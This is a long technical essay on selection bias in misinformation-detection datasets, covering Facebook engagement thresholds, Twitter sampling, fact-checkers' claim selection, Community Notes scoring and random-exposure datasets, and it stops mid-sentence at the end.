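| | Fake news | Other news | Not news |
|---|---|---|---|
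| Share of clicks in the corrected dataset | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| Estimated inclusion probability | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Share divided by probability | 8.3 | 72.0 | 247.8 |
| Rescaled to add up to 100% | 2.5% | 22% | 75.5% |
| Share of clicks in the Nielsen panel | 2.5% | 24% | 74% |

The weighted shares are close to the panel's. Applying the same weights to the original, faulty data gives 3.8% for fake news, because the weights correct for missing links but not for missing users.

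The correction is possible because the panel is a reference sample, meaning one drawn with known probabilities, against which a selected dataset can be compared. The panel contained links from both sides of the threshold, so Allen and colleagues could measure how often each type of link entered Facebook's dataset, which they could not have done with that dataset alone.

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the match rates came from the same panel used as the benchmark. It shows that clicks in the two sources had a similar mix once both covered the same links, but not that the weights would work in another month or country. Allen and colleagues warn that a false story in a large country such as India is much more likely to reach 100 shares than one in a small country.

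The match rate for fake news is also imprecise, because it is based on only about 25 links (2.5% of 1,000). About 21 of them were in the dataset, which is compatible with a true match rate between about 64% and 95%. The corrected share of fake news would be 3.3% at the low end of that range and 2.2% at the high end.

Weighting also assumes that the included links of each type resemble the excluded ones. That may be good enough for estimating how clicks divide among three types, but it is a poor assumption for training a social-context classifier. The excluded links have fewer public shares by definition, and giving more weight to a hoax with 5,000 shares does not show how a hoax with five shares spreads.

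### A fixed threshold on a changing platform

The number of links that reach 100 shares depends partly on how Facebook ranks posts. Suppose a link would collect 90 public shares under one version of the feed, and a change in ranking raises sharing by 20%. The link now collects 108 shares, passes the threshold and enters the dataset with all its views and clicks. A modest growth in its audience therefore appears in the dataset as a jump from nothing. The link then stays in the dataset permanently.

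*Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Giglietto and colleagues, looks for this effect in monthly data from 46 countries between 2017 and 2021. In the ten countries with the most shares, sharing followed almost the same pattern. It fell during 2017, recovered in 2018 and peaked in February and March 2020. India, and to some extent Argentina, differed only because of a known gap in the 2019 data. The pattern held when the researchers kept only links shared mainly within each country.

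Local causes are unlikely to explain why countries with such different politics and news changed in similar ways at the same time. The paper attributes the pattern mainly to Facebook's ranking, which from 2018 favoured posts likely to prompt comments and reshares. The rise began in mid-2019, before COVID-19, although the peak in early 2020 looks like a response to the pandemic.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, since it relies on matching trends to leaked documents and press reports about the ranking. Fraxanet and colleagues found similar turning points in American data, in early 2018 and early 2020, for both news and other links. Both turning points were close to known changes in ranking, but the second also coincided with the start of the pandemic, and the researchers concluded that they could not separate the causes with their data.

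The sharing threshold could also distort trends in misinformation if its effect changes over time. *Cracking Open the European Newsfeed* (Rossi, Giglietto and Marino, 2023) studied links shared in Germany, France and Italy between 2019 and 2022. The number of links in the dataset fell and the percentage from untrustworthy sites rose, but those sites did not gain views. The threshold could have produced some of the rise in that percentage. When people share less, links just above 100 shares drop out of the dataset first, and Facebook's internal analysis found that ordinary links were much more concentrated at low share counts than false links were.

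The same number of shares can also correspond to different numbers of views at different times. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) found that each additional share of a widely circulated American link was associated with about 71 additional views in late 2017, but only 46 in the third quarter of 2020. A developer who trains a classifier on one period and tests it on another may therefore mistake a change in the feed for a change in how misinformation spreads.

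### How privacy noise creates a second threshold

The noise Facebook adds to its counts averages out to zero, so it has little effect on totals over millions of links, but it can overwhelm the figures for a single link. The noise on each count of shares has a standard deviation of 14, and the dataset has a separate count for every combination of month, age, gender and other categories. If an analyst adds up 60 such counts for one link, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 14 × √60, or about 108, so a link with 100 shares could not be reliably distinguished from one with none.

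Researchers discard links with too little engagement. Giglietto and Marino began with about 14.8 million American links and kept the 236,341 for which they could measure the audience's political leaning reliably. They then dropped links to websites without a credibility rating, which left 130,448, less than 1% of the original number. The remaining links averaged about 138,000 shares each, far above the 100 needed to enter the dataset.

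Another team kept only links with more than 2,395 shares because noise affected them less, according to NJIT's *Most Facebook News Links Are Unread by Users Sharing Them, Study Finds*. Such filters make estimates for the remaining links more reliable, but they also allow two studies of the same dataset to describe very different parts of Facebook.

### Rules that favour active users

Many Twitter datasets are built by keyword search. Számely, Galeazzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Easy-access online social media metrics can foster the identification of misinformation sharing users* that these searches over-represent very active users, because people who tweet more often have more chances to use the keyword. The paper includes no measurement of this effect, but its figures allow a rough illustration of its size.

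Researchers scored users by the reliability of the news sites they linked to and compared the bottom 30% with the top 30%. The median user tweeted 3.26 times a day in the bottom group and 1.94 times in the top group. Suppose a dataset is built by searching 30 days of tweets for a keyword that appears in one tweet in 100. The median user in the bottom group would have a 63% chance of entering the dataset, compared with 44% in the top group. The search would over-represent people who share unreliable news even though both groups used the keyword equally often per tweet.

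Számely and colleagues started with 463 survey participants rather than keywords, and collected the accounts that followed them, about 1.67 million in total. Only 240,915 of these had ever shared a link, and only 59,610 had shared one from a website with a reliability rating. Requiring a link from a rated website removed three quarters of the accounts that had shared links and left 3.6% of all the accounts collected.

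Starting from followers creates its own bias, because someone who follows thousands of accounts is more likely to follow one of the 463. The median users in the two groups followed 2,415 and 1,845 accounts. *DomainDemo* instead starts with a panel of more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to US voter records.

Researchers also filter data after collecting it, for example by keeping only posts with at least one comment or users with at least three engagements. Even a minimum of one can have a large effect. Allen and colleagues tested this on the Nielsen links with CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that counted shares by public pages, groups and profiles. Fake news received 2.5% of clicks across all the links, 5.1% among links with at least one CrowdTangle share, and 7.4% among links with at least 100.

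Requiring a minimum number of tweets per user can have the opposite effect. As noted earlier, the GossipCop data averaged about two tweets per sharer of fake stories and eleven per sharer of real ones. If individual counts followed Poisson distributions with those averages, a minimum of three tweets would keep about 32% of the sharers of fake stories and nearly all the sharers of real ones. Real activity is more uneven than that, but the rule would still tend to remove casual sharers of fake stories.

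The one-comment rule for Fakeddit, described earlier, also reduced the proportion of fake items, but the accidental filter in Facebook's data increased the share of clicks going to fake news. The direction of the bias depends on who the inactive users are and what the rule counts, so developers need to compare their data before and after each filter.

### What data interfaces leave out

Researchers outside a platform usually collect data through an API, an interface that lets their software request posts. In 2022, Twitter's Search API covered the previous seven days and was somewhat unreliable for past tweets, according to *Understanding the Twitter Compliance API* (Snurb, 2022). Its Streaming API delivered new tweets that matched a search, but only while the researcher's computer stayed connected. If the connection failed just as a rumour broke, the dataset would lack the first reactions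 to it.

Different interfaces can also count different posts. CrowdTangle included every post containing a given link, while Facebook's Graph API counted only posts that displayed a preview of the linked page. In *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023), the researchers adjusted for this difference but still found 455 links with more public interactions than public and private interactions combined, which should be impossible. They removed those links.

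CrowdTangle's narrow definition of a public share also excluded some links. About 30% of the links to other news in Allen and colleagues' panel had no CrowdTangle shares, so a dataset built from CrowdTangle would have missed them, even though people had clicked on them in Facebook's feed.

Even a random sample can leave out much of the data a social-context classifier needs. If an interface delivers a random 10% of reposts, the proportion that concern false stories will be about right. But the graph that Kim and colleagues built links two articles when the same user reposted both. The chance that both reposts are in the sample is 0.1 × 0.1, so the sample keeps only about 1% of the evidence for links between articles.

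Sampling also breaks long reply trees into fragments. If the interface samples replies independently at 10%, a chain of three replies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being captured in full. The classifier may then treat a widely discussed post as one that drew little response. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023) provides a complete 24 hours of Twitter data, so researchers can draw samples from it and compare the resulting graphs with the full ones.

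### Posts and accounts that disappear

Some datasets contain only post IDs, so anyone who uses them has to download the posts again, and by then some will no longer be available. In *How does Misinformation Tracer work?*, Chen warns that accounts can disappear quickly and that repeating a collection may not give the same results, but does not expect a significant difference when the sample is large.

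A large sample helps only if the losses are unrelated to what the classifier is trained to predict. Suppose a dataset originally had 500 false posts and 500 true ones, and 40% of the false posts and 10% of the true ones have since disappeared. A researcher who rebuilds it will get 300 false posts and 450 true ones, so the false share falls from 50% to 40%. At the same loss rates, the share would fall just as much in a dataset a thousand times larger. The remaining false posts may also be unusual, since they include those that moderators failed to notice.

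Facebook's dataset similarly leaves out the actions of users who later deleted their accounts. Bailey and colleagues could not establish exactly what Facebook had changed between releases, because they worked on Facebook's servers and had not kept a copy of an earlier version.

Missing accounts can also create misleading patterns among those that remain. Számely and colleagues found that older Twitter accounts tended to share more reliable news. They mention two possible explanations. People with more experience of the platform may judge sources better, or Twitter may have removed accounts that shared very unreliable material. Older accounts have had more time to be suspended, so those that survive could look more reliable even if experience made no difference. A classifier that uses account age would then learn partly from Twitter's past suspensions, and its predictions could fail if the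 platform changed its moderation policy.

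## How posts are selected for labelling

Before a classifier can learn from a post, someone has to label it true or false. Professional fact-checkers and volunteers can examine only a small share of the posts that circulate. They often pick posts because they already look wrong, so whether a post gets labelled depends partly on whether it is true.

### How fact-checkers choose

On Facebook and Instagram, software suggests some posts for fact-checkers to review, based partly on user reports. The fact-checkers choose which of these to examine and also add claims they find themselves.

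Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looks for claims in the news media, politics and social media. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) lists five grounds on which Full Fact selects them. The charity looks for claims about current public debates, typically from major politicians or news outlets, and claims that could harm people's lives. It also considers claims that have spread widely or could reach many people, claims that illustrate a common form of misinformation or a tactic, and posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged and that qualify for Meta's fact-checking programme.

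Full Fact doesn't always publish investigations that are inconclusive or find no misinformation. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the published checks towards false claims and clear-cut cases. Their dataset consists of 112 published checks of content that AI may have generated or altered. All 112 items were false in some way, although 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. A classifier trained on them alone would therefore have no true examples to learn from.

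Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. Confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Such content probably became more common, but fact-checkers may also have become more interested in it.

### From verdicts to training labels

Developers who reuse published verdicts make further selections. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of about 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations. Its developers sorted the verdicts into "factual", "misinformation" and "other", then discarded the "other" group, which held inconclusive verdicts such as "not sure". They counted "half true" as misinformation and dropped claims on which fact-checkers disagreed.

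About 95% of the remaining claims were misinformation. A program that labelled everything misinformation would therefore be 95% accurate, so the developers reported a separate score for each category. The GossipCop dataset includes true articles added from a trusted outlet, E! Online. The developers decided against adding articles this way because a classifier might learn to tell the sources apart instead of telling true claims from false ones.

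Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022), in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, use the term "claim selection bias" for the bias that arises because fact-checkers choose which claims to check. They instead used lists of reliable and unreliable news sites to label 14,644 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, and the replies and reposts that followed, by the sites the tweets linked to. This method doesn't need fact-checkers to pick each claim, but its labels, like Li and Gao's, cover only posts with links. It also mislabels posts that link to a hoax to criticise it, so Sharma and colleagues used a model to find and correct doubtful labels.

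Researchers can also use models to select the posts that human annotators see. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) did this to find cancer misinformation among 134,213 Reddit posts, because a random sample would have contained few examples. A language model, Qwen, picked out 1,813 candidates, and three other models then reviewed them. All four labelled 369 as misinformation. The study also selected 200 posts that the models agreed were not misinformation.

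This saves annotators' time, but it favours easy cases. The other models disagreed with about 80% of Qwen's candidates. A false post that Qwen missed could enter the agreed negative group only if the other models missed it too. A classifier tested on such a set would probably look more accurate than it would on ordinary posts.

### Selective labels

Selective labels are labels that exist only for cases picked out by an earlier decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named the problem and illustrated it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so a model trained on released defendants has no outcomes for those who were detained.

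*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they suspect are ill, so the tested patients don't represent all patients. Doctors may also have information that a model lacks, such as how a patient looked. Fact-checkers similarly use knowledge of a subject or speaker that a classifier never receives.

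Selection bias affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve. A detector can therefore score well on posts that fact-checkers chose and still perform badly on the rest.

Somebody can often check an unlabelled post later, so researchers can draw a random sample of these posts and find out what the fact-checkers missed. Researchers who study bail decisions can't do the same, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court.

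### How selection creates a false pattern

Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are false and 1,000 are viral. Being false and being viral are independent, so 10% of both viral and non-viral posts are false. Fact-checkers label every viral post. Of the other posts, they label half of the false ones and 1% of the true ones.

| | Viral posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 100 | 900 |
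| True posts | 900 | 8,100 |
| Share false among all posts | 10% | 10% |
| False posts with a label | 100 | 450 |
| True posts with a label | 900 | 81 |
| Share false among labelled posts | 10% | 85% |

A classifier trained on the labelled posts would learn to associate low engagement with falsehood. If it used engagement alone, it would classify viral posts as true and all others as false. It would be right for 1,350 of the 1,531 labelled posts (88%) but only 1,800 of the 10,000 posts on the whole platform (18%), because it would classify as false 8,100 true posts that few people shared.

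The size of the distortion follows from a short formula:

odds of falsehood among labelled posts = odds among all posts × (share of false posts labelled ÷ share of true posts labelled)

Of the posts that aren't viral, 900 are false and 8,100 are true, so the odds that a post is false are 1 to 9. Fact-checkers label 50% of the false posts and 1% of the true ones, which multiplies the odds by 50, to about 5.6 to 1 among labelled posts. They label every viral post, so the odds among those stay at 1 to 9.

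The pattern appears because false posts are more likely to be labelled than equally unpopular true ones. Fact-checkers can produce this difference without knowing in advance which posts are false, because they respond to user reports and to claims that sound implausible. The small number of labels for unpopular posts does not cause the pattern, because if fact-checkers had picked 531 of those 9,000 posts at random, about 53 would have been false, which is still 10%.

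Selective publication makes the selection bias worse. If the fact-checkers publish every verdict of "false" but only a tenth of their verdicts of "true", the apparent share of false posts rises to 53% among viral posts and 98% among the others.

Other selection rules can reverse the pattern. If fact-checkers labelled most viral hoaxes but few viral true stories, high engagement would look like a sign of falsehood. If the rules differ between languages or communities, the classifier's error rates may differ between them too.

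Inverse propensity weighting would correct the bias in this example. Each labelled false post that isn't viral would count twice and each true one 100 times, which restores the original counts of 900 false and 8,100 true posts. But the developer would need to know the labelling rates of 50% and 1%, which can't be estimated from the labelled posts alone. Without outside information or further assumptions, the developer can only set bounds on how many unlabelled posts are false.

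### Who writes and rates Community Notes

Community Notes contributors choose which posts to annotate, and they rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Only contributors can see a note until it gets enough support, as *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains.

Most Community Notes are never displayed on X. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that X had displayed 10.0% of them. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) found a similar rate, 10.7%, among 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026.

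Earlier studies reviewed by Chuai and colleagues found that contributors tend to annotate posts by political opponents and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Contributors annotate Republicans' posts more often than Democrats', while users who request notes disproportionately target Democrats. We can't tell from these findings how much of the difference comes from contributors' preferences and how much from the posts themselves. Contributors also choose posts from larger accounts than professional fact-checkers do.

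Raters are also selected, because people normally rate a note after X has shown them the post, so the ranking system affects who rates it. X also shows some notes to contributors at random and marks the resulting ratings in its public data. Excluding "somewhat helpful" ratings, Laprevotte found that 90.8% of these ratings on notes X had published were "helpful". Random prompts reduce the feed's influence on who rates a note, although contributors can presumably still ignore them.

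### How X separates quality from viewpoint

If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. Its main scoring model instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It codes a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0, and predicts each rating with this equation:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the leniency of rater u, and i_n is the helpfulness of note n. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the model infers from past ratings. In practice, negative values correspond to the political left and positive values to the right. The product f_u f_n is positive when rater and note lean the same way, so the model predicts a more favourable rating, and such a rating raises i_n by less.

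The fitted values are those that best match all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the model tends to attribute support to shared viewpoint rather than to a high i_n. To appear publicly, a note generally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass further checks.

An invented example shows how missing ratings can distort the model's estimates. Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Both sides find note A fairly helpful. All left-leaning raters like note B, but 90% of right-leaning raters reject it.

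| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Helpfulness (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) | Passes both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A, everyone rates | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| Note A, only the left rates | 0.7 | None | 0.08 | −0.42 | No |
| Note B, everyone rates | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.45 | No |
| Note B, two thirds of its critics don't rate | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.38 | Yes |

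When only the left rates note A, the model can't separate the note's quality from its appeal to left-leaning raters. Because of its penalties, the model attributes five sixths of the support to viewpoint, so the note fails even though it is good. Note B's ratings are missing not at random, because most of its right-leaning critics skip it while the few people on the right who like it all rate it. Opinion on the right therefore looks more favourable than it is.

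The model also has little information about people who rarely rate. According to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), it treats new raters as politically neutral until they have submitted enough ratings. Support from several newcomers with the same politics can therefore look broader than it is.

### Too few ratings, and ratings that change

The penalty on i_n has another effect, which Laprevotte compares to giving every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If r is the average support left after removing the general tendency, leniency and viewpoint, and k is the number of ratings, then:

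i_n = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

With an r of 0.5, note A would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. A note on a post that few contributors see may never get that many, so the post can go unlabelled even if everyone who rates the note likes it.

Notes on X often miss the helpfulness threshold because they receive too few ratings. Laprevotte identified 529,847 notes that met every main requirement except this threshold. About a third had high enough average support but too few ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Since November 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish some notes with fewer ratings.

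Publishing a note then changes who responds to it. Chuai and colleagues found that ratings rose sharply once a note became public, with more support from people who shared the note author's viewpoint and more negative ratings from people who opposed it. Of the notes that X had displayed, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. This happened more often when the post was about politics or health, or when the post's author was influential or left-leaning. A dataset of notes that are still public will therefore under-represent those posts compared with one of every note ever displayed.

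### Simulated raters and real ones

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests X's scoring code on simulated notes, because nobody knows the true helpfulness of every real note. The researchers gave every simulated note and rater known values for the terms in the equation, generated ratings from those values, and compared the algorithm's decisions with the correct ones.

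In a simple test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful. The main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, so the average rater judged fewer than 1% of the notes. Truong and colleagues used X's data to set the mix of ratings and the number of ratings per note and per rater. They then varied the raters' leniency, the polarisation of raters and notes, and raters' preference for notes from their own side, and ran each setting 50 times.

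The algorithm now missed many more helpful notes. It failed to publish 30 to 40% of them in a baseline without polarisation or a preference for either side, and more than 40% across the tests that varied these conditions. It missed more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful. Both kinds of error rose when raters chose notes from their own side and fell when they chose notes from the other side.

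The main simulations also made notes vary more in helpfulness, so missing ratings explain only part of the increase over the simple test. The worst results also depend on extreme settings. Both the randomly prompted ratings and a study cited by Laprevotte suggest that published notes on X are much better than the 80% figure implies. In that study, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The simulations are more convincing about helpful notes that never appear, because Laprevotte found many real notes with strong support but too few ratings.

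In the field study *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had a language model write 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026 and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. To compare notes fairly, Li and Bakker also ran an analysis using only people who had rated every note on a post.

These common raters closely resembled the full group in leniency and political leaning. The 663 posts they covered also had a similar mix of topics to the full set of 1,597 (p = 0.444). Restricting the analysis to more thorough raters therefore introduced little visible bias.

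This doesn't contradict the simulations, because both groups had chosen to rate. Comparing them can't show how raters differ from contributors who saw a note and ignored it. Two groups with the same overall politics could also choose different notes to rate.

The study confirms that the number of ratings affects whether a note becomes public. With all ratings included, 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes became public. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from common raters, just 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes qualified, largely because each note had far fewer ratings.

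Timing affected the labels too. Individual raters judged the AI notes more favourably, yet X published fewer of them. AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Like Full Fact, the AI writer also left out many unclear cases. It skipped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because people seemed unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% because it had too little evidence.

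### Meta's move to crowd notes

In January 2025, Meta moved to end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States and replace them with crowd notes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes*. It began testing the notes that March, using X's published algorithm. Truong and colleagues report that by July, about 70,000 users had written around 15,000 notes. Meta published about 6% of the notes, which would be roughly 900.

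The change from professional verdicts to crowd notes affected both which posts are labelled and what form the label takes. A crowd note needs agreement between people who usually disagree, whereas a professional could give a verdict alone, so posts on divisive subjects are now more likely to remain unlabelled. A note also explains a problem in free text, which developers have to convert into "true" or "false". CommunityFact used a language model to do this.

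By late 2026, Meta was using crowd notes in the United States and still working with professional fact-checkers elsewhere. Laprevotte reports that Meta's oversight board had judged in March that the notes were too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries. Meta nevertheless went ahead with its Latin American tests in September.

A developer who combines Meta's labels from before and after 2025, or from the United States and elsewhere, therefore mixes two selection processes. An apparent change in American misinformation could come from the switch to volunteers. Outsiders would struggle to tell a real change from an effect of the switch because Meta, unlike X, does not release data on its contributors, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025).

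## Detecting and measuring the bias

A developer can't measure selection bias from an engagement dataset alone, because the dataset doesn't contain the posts and users it left out. Most methods compare the dataset with data collected another way, such as a record of what people saw or a set of posts that a platform showed at random. Without such a comparison, a developer can still calculate how wrong a result could be.

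### Recording what people see

A browser panel is a group of people who agree to install software that records what appears on their screens. Unlike an engagement log, it captures the posts they scroll past. *A Comparative Study of News Exposure and Consumption On and Off Facebook* (Amieur, Chouaki and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of 642 Americans recruited between November 2020 and February 2021 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers asked them to run a desktop browser extension for six weeks.

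The extension recorded Facebook posts that came from or linked to any of 4,149 news outlets, and measured how long each post stayed visible. It captured 123,995 posts from 467 users, and the median post stayed visible for six seconds. Sources known for misinformation supplied 5.9% of the news that participants saw on Facebook, but only 2.6% of the news they read on other websites.

A developer could use the 5.9% as a benchmark for an engagement dataset from Facebook. The dataset would need to cover the same country and months, and the developer would have to label its news sources with the same list. The comparison then gives a relative inclusion rate:

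relative inclusion rate = odds of misinformation in the dataset ÷ odds of misinformation in the panel

If misinformation sources made up 15% of the dataset, their odds would be 0.176 in the dataset and 0.063 in the panel, a ratio of 2.8. An exposure to a misinformation source would then have been 2.8 times as likely to produce a record in the dataset as any other news exposure. Because the panel measures exposure, the ratio reflects only the filtering that happens after exposure, and can't be used to tell whether Facebook's ranking favoured those sources.

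The panel's members volunteered, so it is not a true reference sample. Women made up 65% of participants but 55% of Facebook's American users. Counting each woman 0.85 times and each man 1.29 times would correct this imbalance, but no such weight can correct for the absence of people who refuse to install tracking software. The extension also missed everything that participants saw on their phones.

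A few heavy users can also dominate the results. Participants received a median of 50 news posts and a mean of 266. A thousand posts from one person's feed provide little information about other people's feeds, so a developer should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole users instead of individual posts.

### Sampling posts by their views

Researchers can also select posts according to how many people saw them. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, leads the SIMODS project, which does this for six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The project published its first results in *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025). *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) repeated the measurement with posts from October 2025.

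For the second round, the researchers used about 100 search terms in each language to collect 3.3 million posts on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They used a language model to remove irrelevant posts, then drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Professional fact-checkers labelled the sample, and a second fact-checker in each country reviewed 100 posts per platform.

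When posts are sampled in proportion to their views, the percentage of false posts in the sample estimates their share of views. If a platform has 1,000 false posts with 1,000 views each and 9,000 true posts with 5,000 views each, false posts are 10% of all posts but receive 2.2% of views. A sample of 500 would contain about 50 false posts if every post had the same chance of selection, and about 11 if the chance were proportional to views. Weighting each post in the second sample by one divided by its views would recover the 10%. A developer therefore has to decide whether the classifier's target is the posts on a platform or the posts that people see.

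Science Feedback calculated prevalence by dividing the number of misinformation posts by the total number of misinformation, credible and unverifiable posts. The table combines its October figures with those PPC Land reported for the first round, which covered March and April 2025.

| Platform | Spring 2025 | October 2025 | 95% confidence interval for October |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25.0% | 22.6% to 27.5% |
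| Facebook | 13% | 14.9% | 13.2% to 16.8% |
| YouTube | 8% | 12.3% | 10.6% to 13.9% |
| X | 11% | 10.6% | 9.0% to 12.2% |
| Instagram | 8% | 7.7% | 6.5% to 9.2% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.5% |

The formula leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading narrative without making a false claim. Including both in the denominator would lower the figure for X from 10.6% to about 8%. To compare a training set with these figures, a developer would have to sort its posts into the same categories.

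The figures also apply only to five contentious topics rather than to everything on each platform. Half of the search terms were either ambiguous or typical of misinformation, and a different list could have given different results. The confidence intervals account for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of search terms, which project members have examined in a separate study.

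Weighting by views partly makes up for search tools that rank unreliable posts low, because a widely seen post is likely to enter the sample wherever it ranks in the results. It can't make up for posts that the search never returns. The clearest increases between the two rounds were on TikTok and YouTube, the two platforms that newly gave the project access to their APIs, so some of the increase could come from the change in how the researchers collected posts.

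SIMODS also found that, on X, accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation received about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with a similar number of followers. On YouTube, they received about eleven times as much. A dataset that includes only posts with a minimum number of reactions would favour those accounts over credible ones of the same size. The comparison adjusts for followers but not for views, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from the audience's response.

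### Showing posts at random

Panels and view-weighted samples describe what people saw after a system ranked the posts. To learn how people would react to other posts, a platform has to show them some posts at random. Because the platform sets the probabilities, it knows the exposure propensity of each random post and doesn't have to estimate it.

Recommender system researchers have several datasets of this kind. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares earlier ones with a new one from the Chinese video app Kuaishou.

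| Dataset | Ordinary data | Data from random exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 311,704 ratings by 15,400 users | 54,000 ratings by 5,400 users, each given 10 random items |
| Coat | 24 self-chosen items rated by each of 290 users | 16 random items rated by each of the same users |
| Open Bandit | 24.0 million interactions with 80 items | 2.7 million interactions with the same number of items |
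| KuaiRand | 322 million recommendations | 1.19 million random exposures to 7,583 videos |

For Yahoo! R3 and Coat, the researchers asked people to rate random items. KuaiRand instead records how people behaved when they didn't know that a video was random. Each time Kuaishou's recommender produced a list of videos, the software had a fixed probability of replacing one randomly chosen video with another drawn uniformly at random from a pool of 7,583 videos. Over about two weeks in April and May 2022, the software recorded 12 kinds of reaction, including likes and viewing time.

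The average reaction to the random videos estimates how these users respond to the whole pool. Comparing it with the average for ordinary recommendations shows how much the ranker's choices change the measured reaction. The invented figures below show why this could matter for misinformation.

| | False posts | True posts | False compared with true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers who react in the ordinary log | 6% | 5% | 1.2 times |
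| Viewers who react after random exposure | 3% | 1% | 3 times |

The ranker shows both true and false posts to people who are likely to react to them, which hides most of the difference in reaction rates. A model trained on the ordinary engagement log would learn that a high reaction rate is only a weak sign of falsehood, although the same people react to randomly chosen false posts three times as often as to randomly chosen true ones.

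KuaiRand shows how unevenly ordinary logs can cover a platform's content. Its 322 million ordinary recommendations covered 32 million videos, an average of about ten per video. Videos in the random pool received an average of 156 random exposures each, enough for a rough estimate of a video's appeal even if the recommender would have shown it to almost nobody.

Random exposure doesn't remove every kind of selection. Gao and colleagues started with more than 200,000 users but kept only the 27,285 who had seen at least ten random videos, which favours heavy users. Those who remained averaged about 11,800 ordinary recommendations in a month, or nearly 400 a day. The researchers had also removed advertisements and other spam from the pool of videos.

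These datasets were made for research on recommendations, not misinformation. The closest equivalent for misinformation described so far is X's practice of showing some Community Notes to randomly chosen contributors. This randomises who sees a note, but not who sees the post it is attached to. Twitter's test of a chronological feed assigned users to feeds at random, but the posts they saw still depended on whom they followed.

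A platform could build a misinformation version of KuaiRand by inserting random posts into feeds, logging every exposure and sending a random sample of the inserted posts to fact-checkers. If 1% of posts were false and 2% of viewers reacted, an experiment as large as KuaiRand would record about 240 reactions to false posts, enough to estimate the overall reaction rate to them to within about 13%. But a pool of 7,583 posts would contain only about 76 false ones, with roughly three reactions each, far too few to train a classifier on how individual posts spread.

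Such an experiment would also deliberately show people some false posts. A platform could limit the harm by excluding posts it already considers dangerous, but then the results would not apply to those posts.

### Training a classifier to find the difference

A developer who has a sample from the target population can use a classifier to compare it with the dataset on many features at once. The developer labels cases from the dataset 1 and cases from the population sample 0, then trains the classifier to tell them apart. The inputs could include a post's length, language and topic, or its author's age and activity. The method doesn't require fact-checkers' verdicts for either sample.

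The usual measure is the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a random case from the dataset a higher score than a random case from the population, with ties counting as half. The developer should calculate it on cases the model didn't train on. An AUC near 0.5 means the model separates the two samples no better than chance, and an AUC near 1 means it separates them almost perfectly. To check whether a value such as 0.53 could be due to chance, the developer can shuffle the labels many times, retrain the model each time and count how often the AUC is at least as high.

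The model's output also shows which kinds of case the dataset over-represents. If p is the estimated probability that a case with features x came from the dataset, then:

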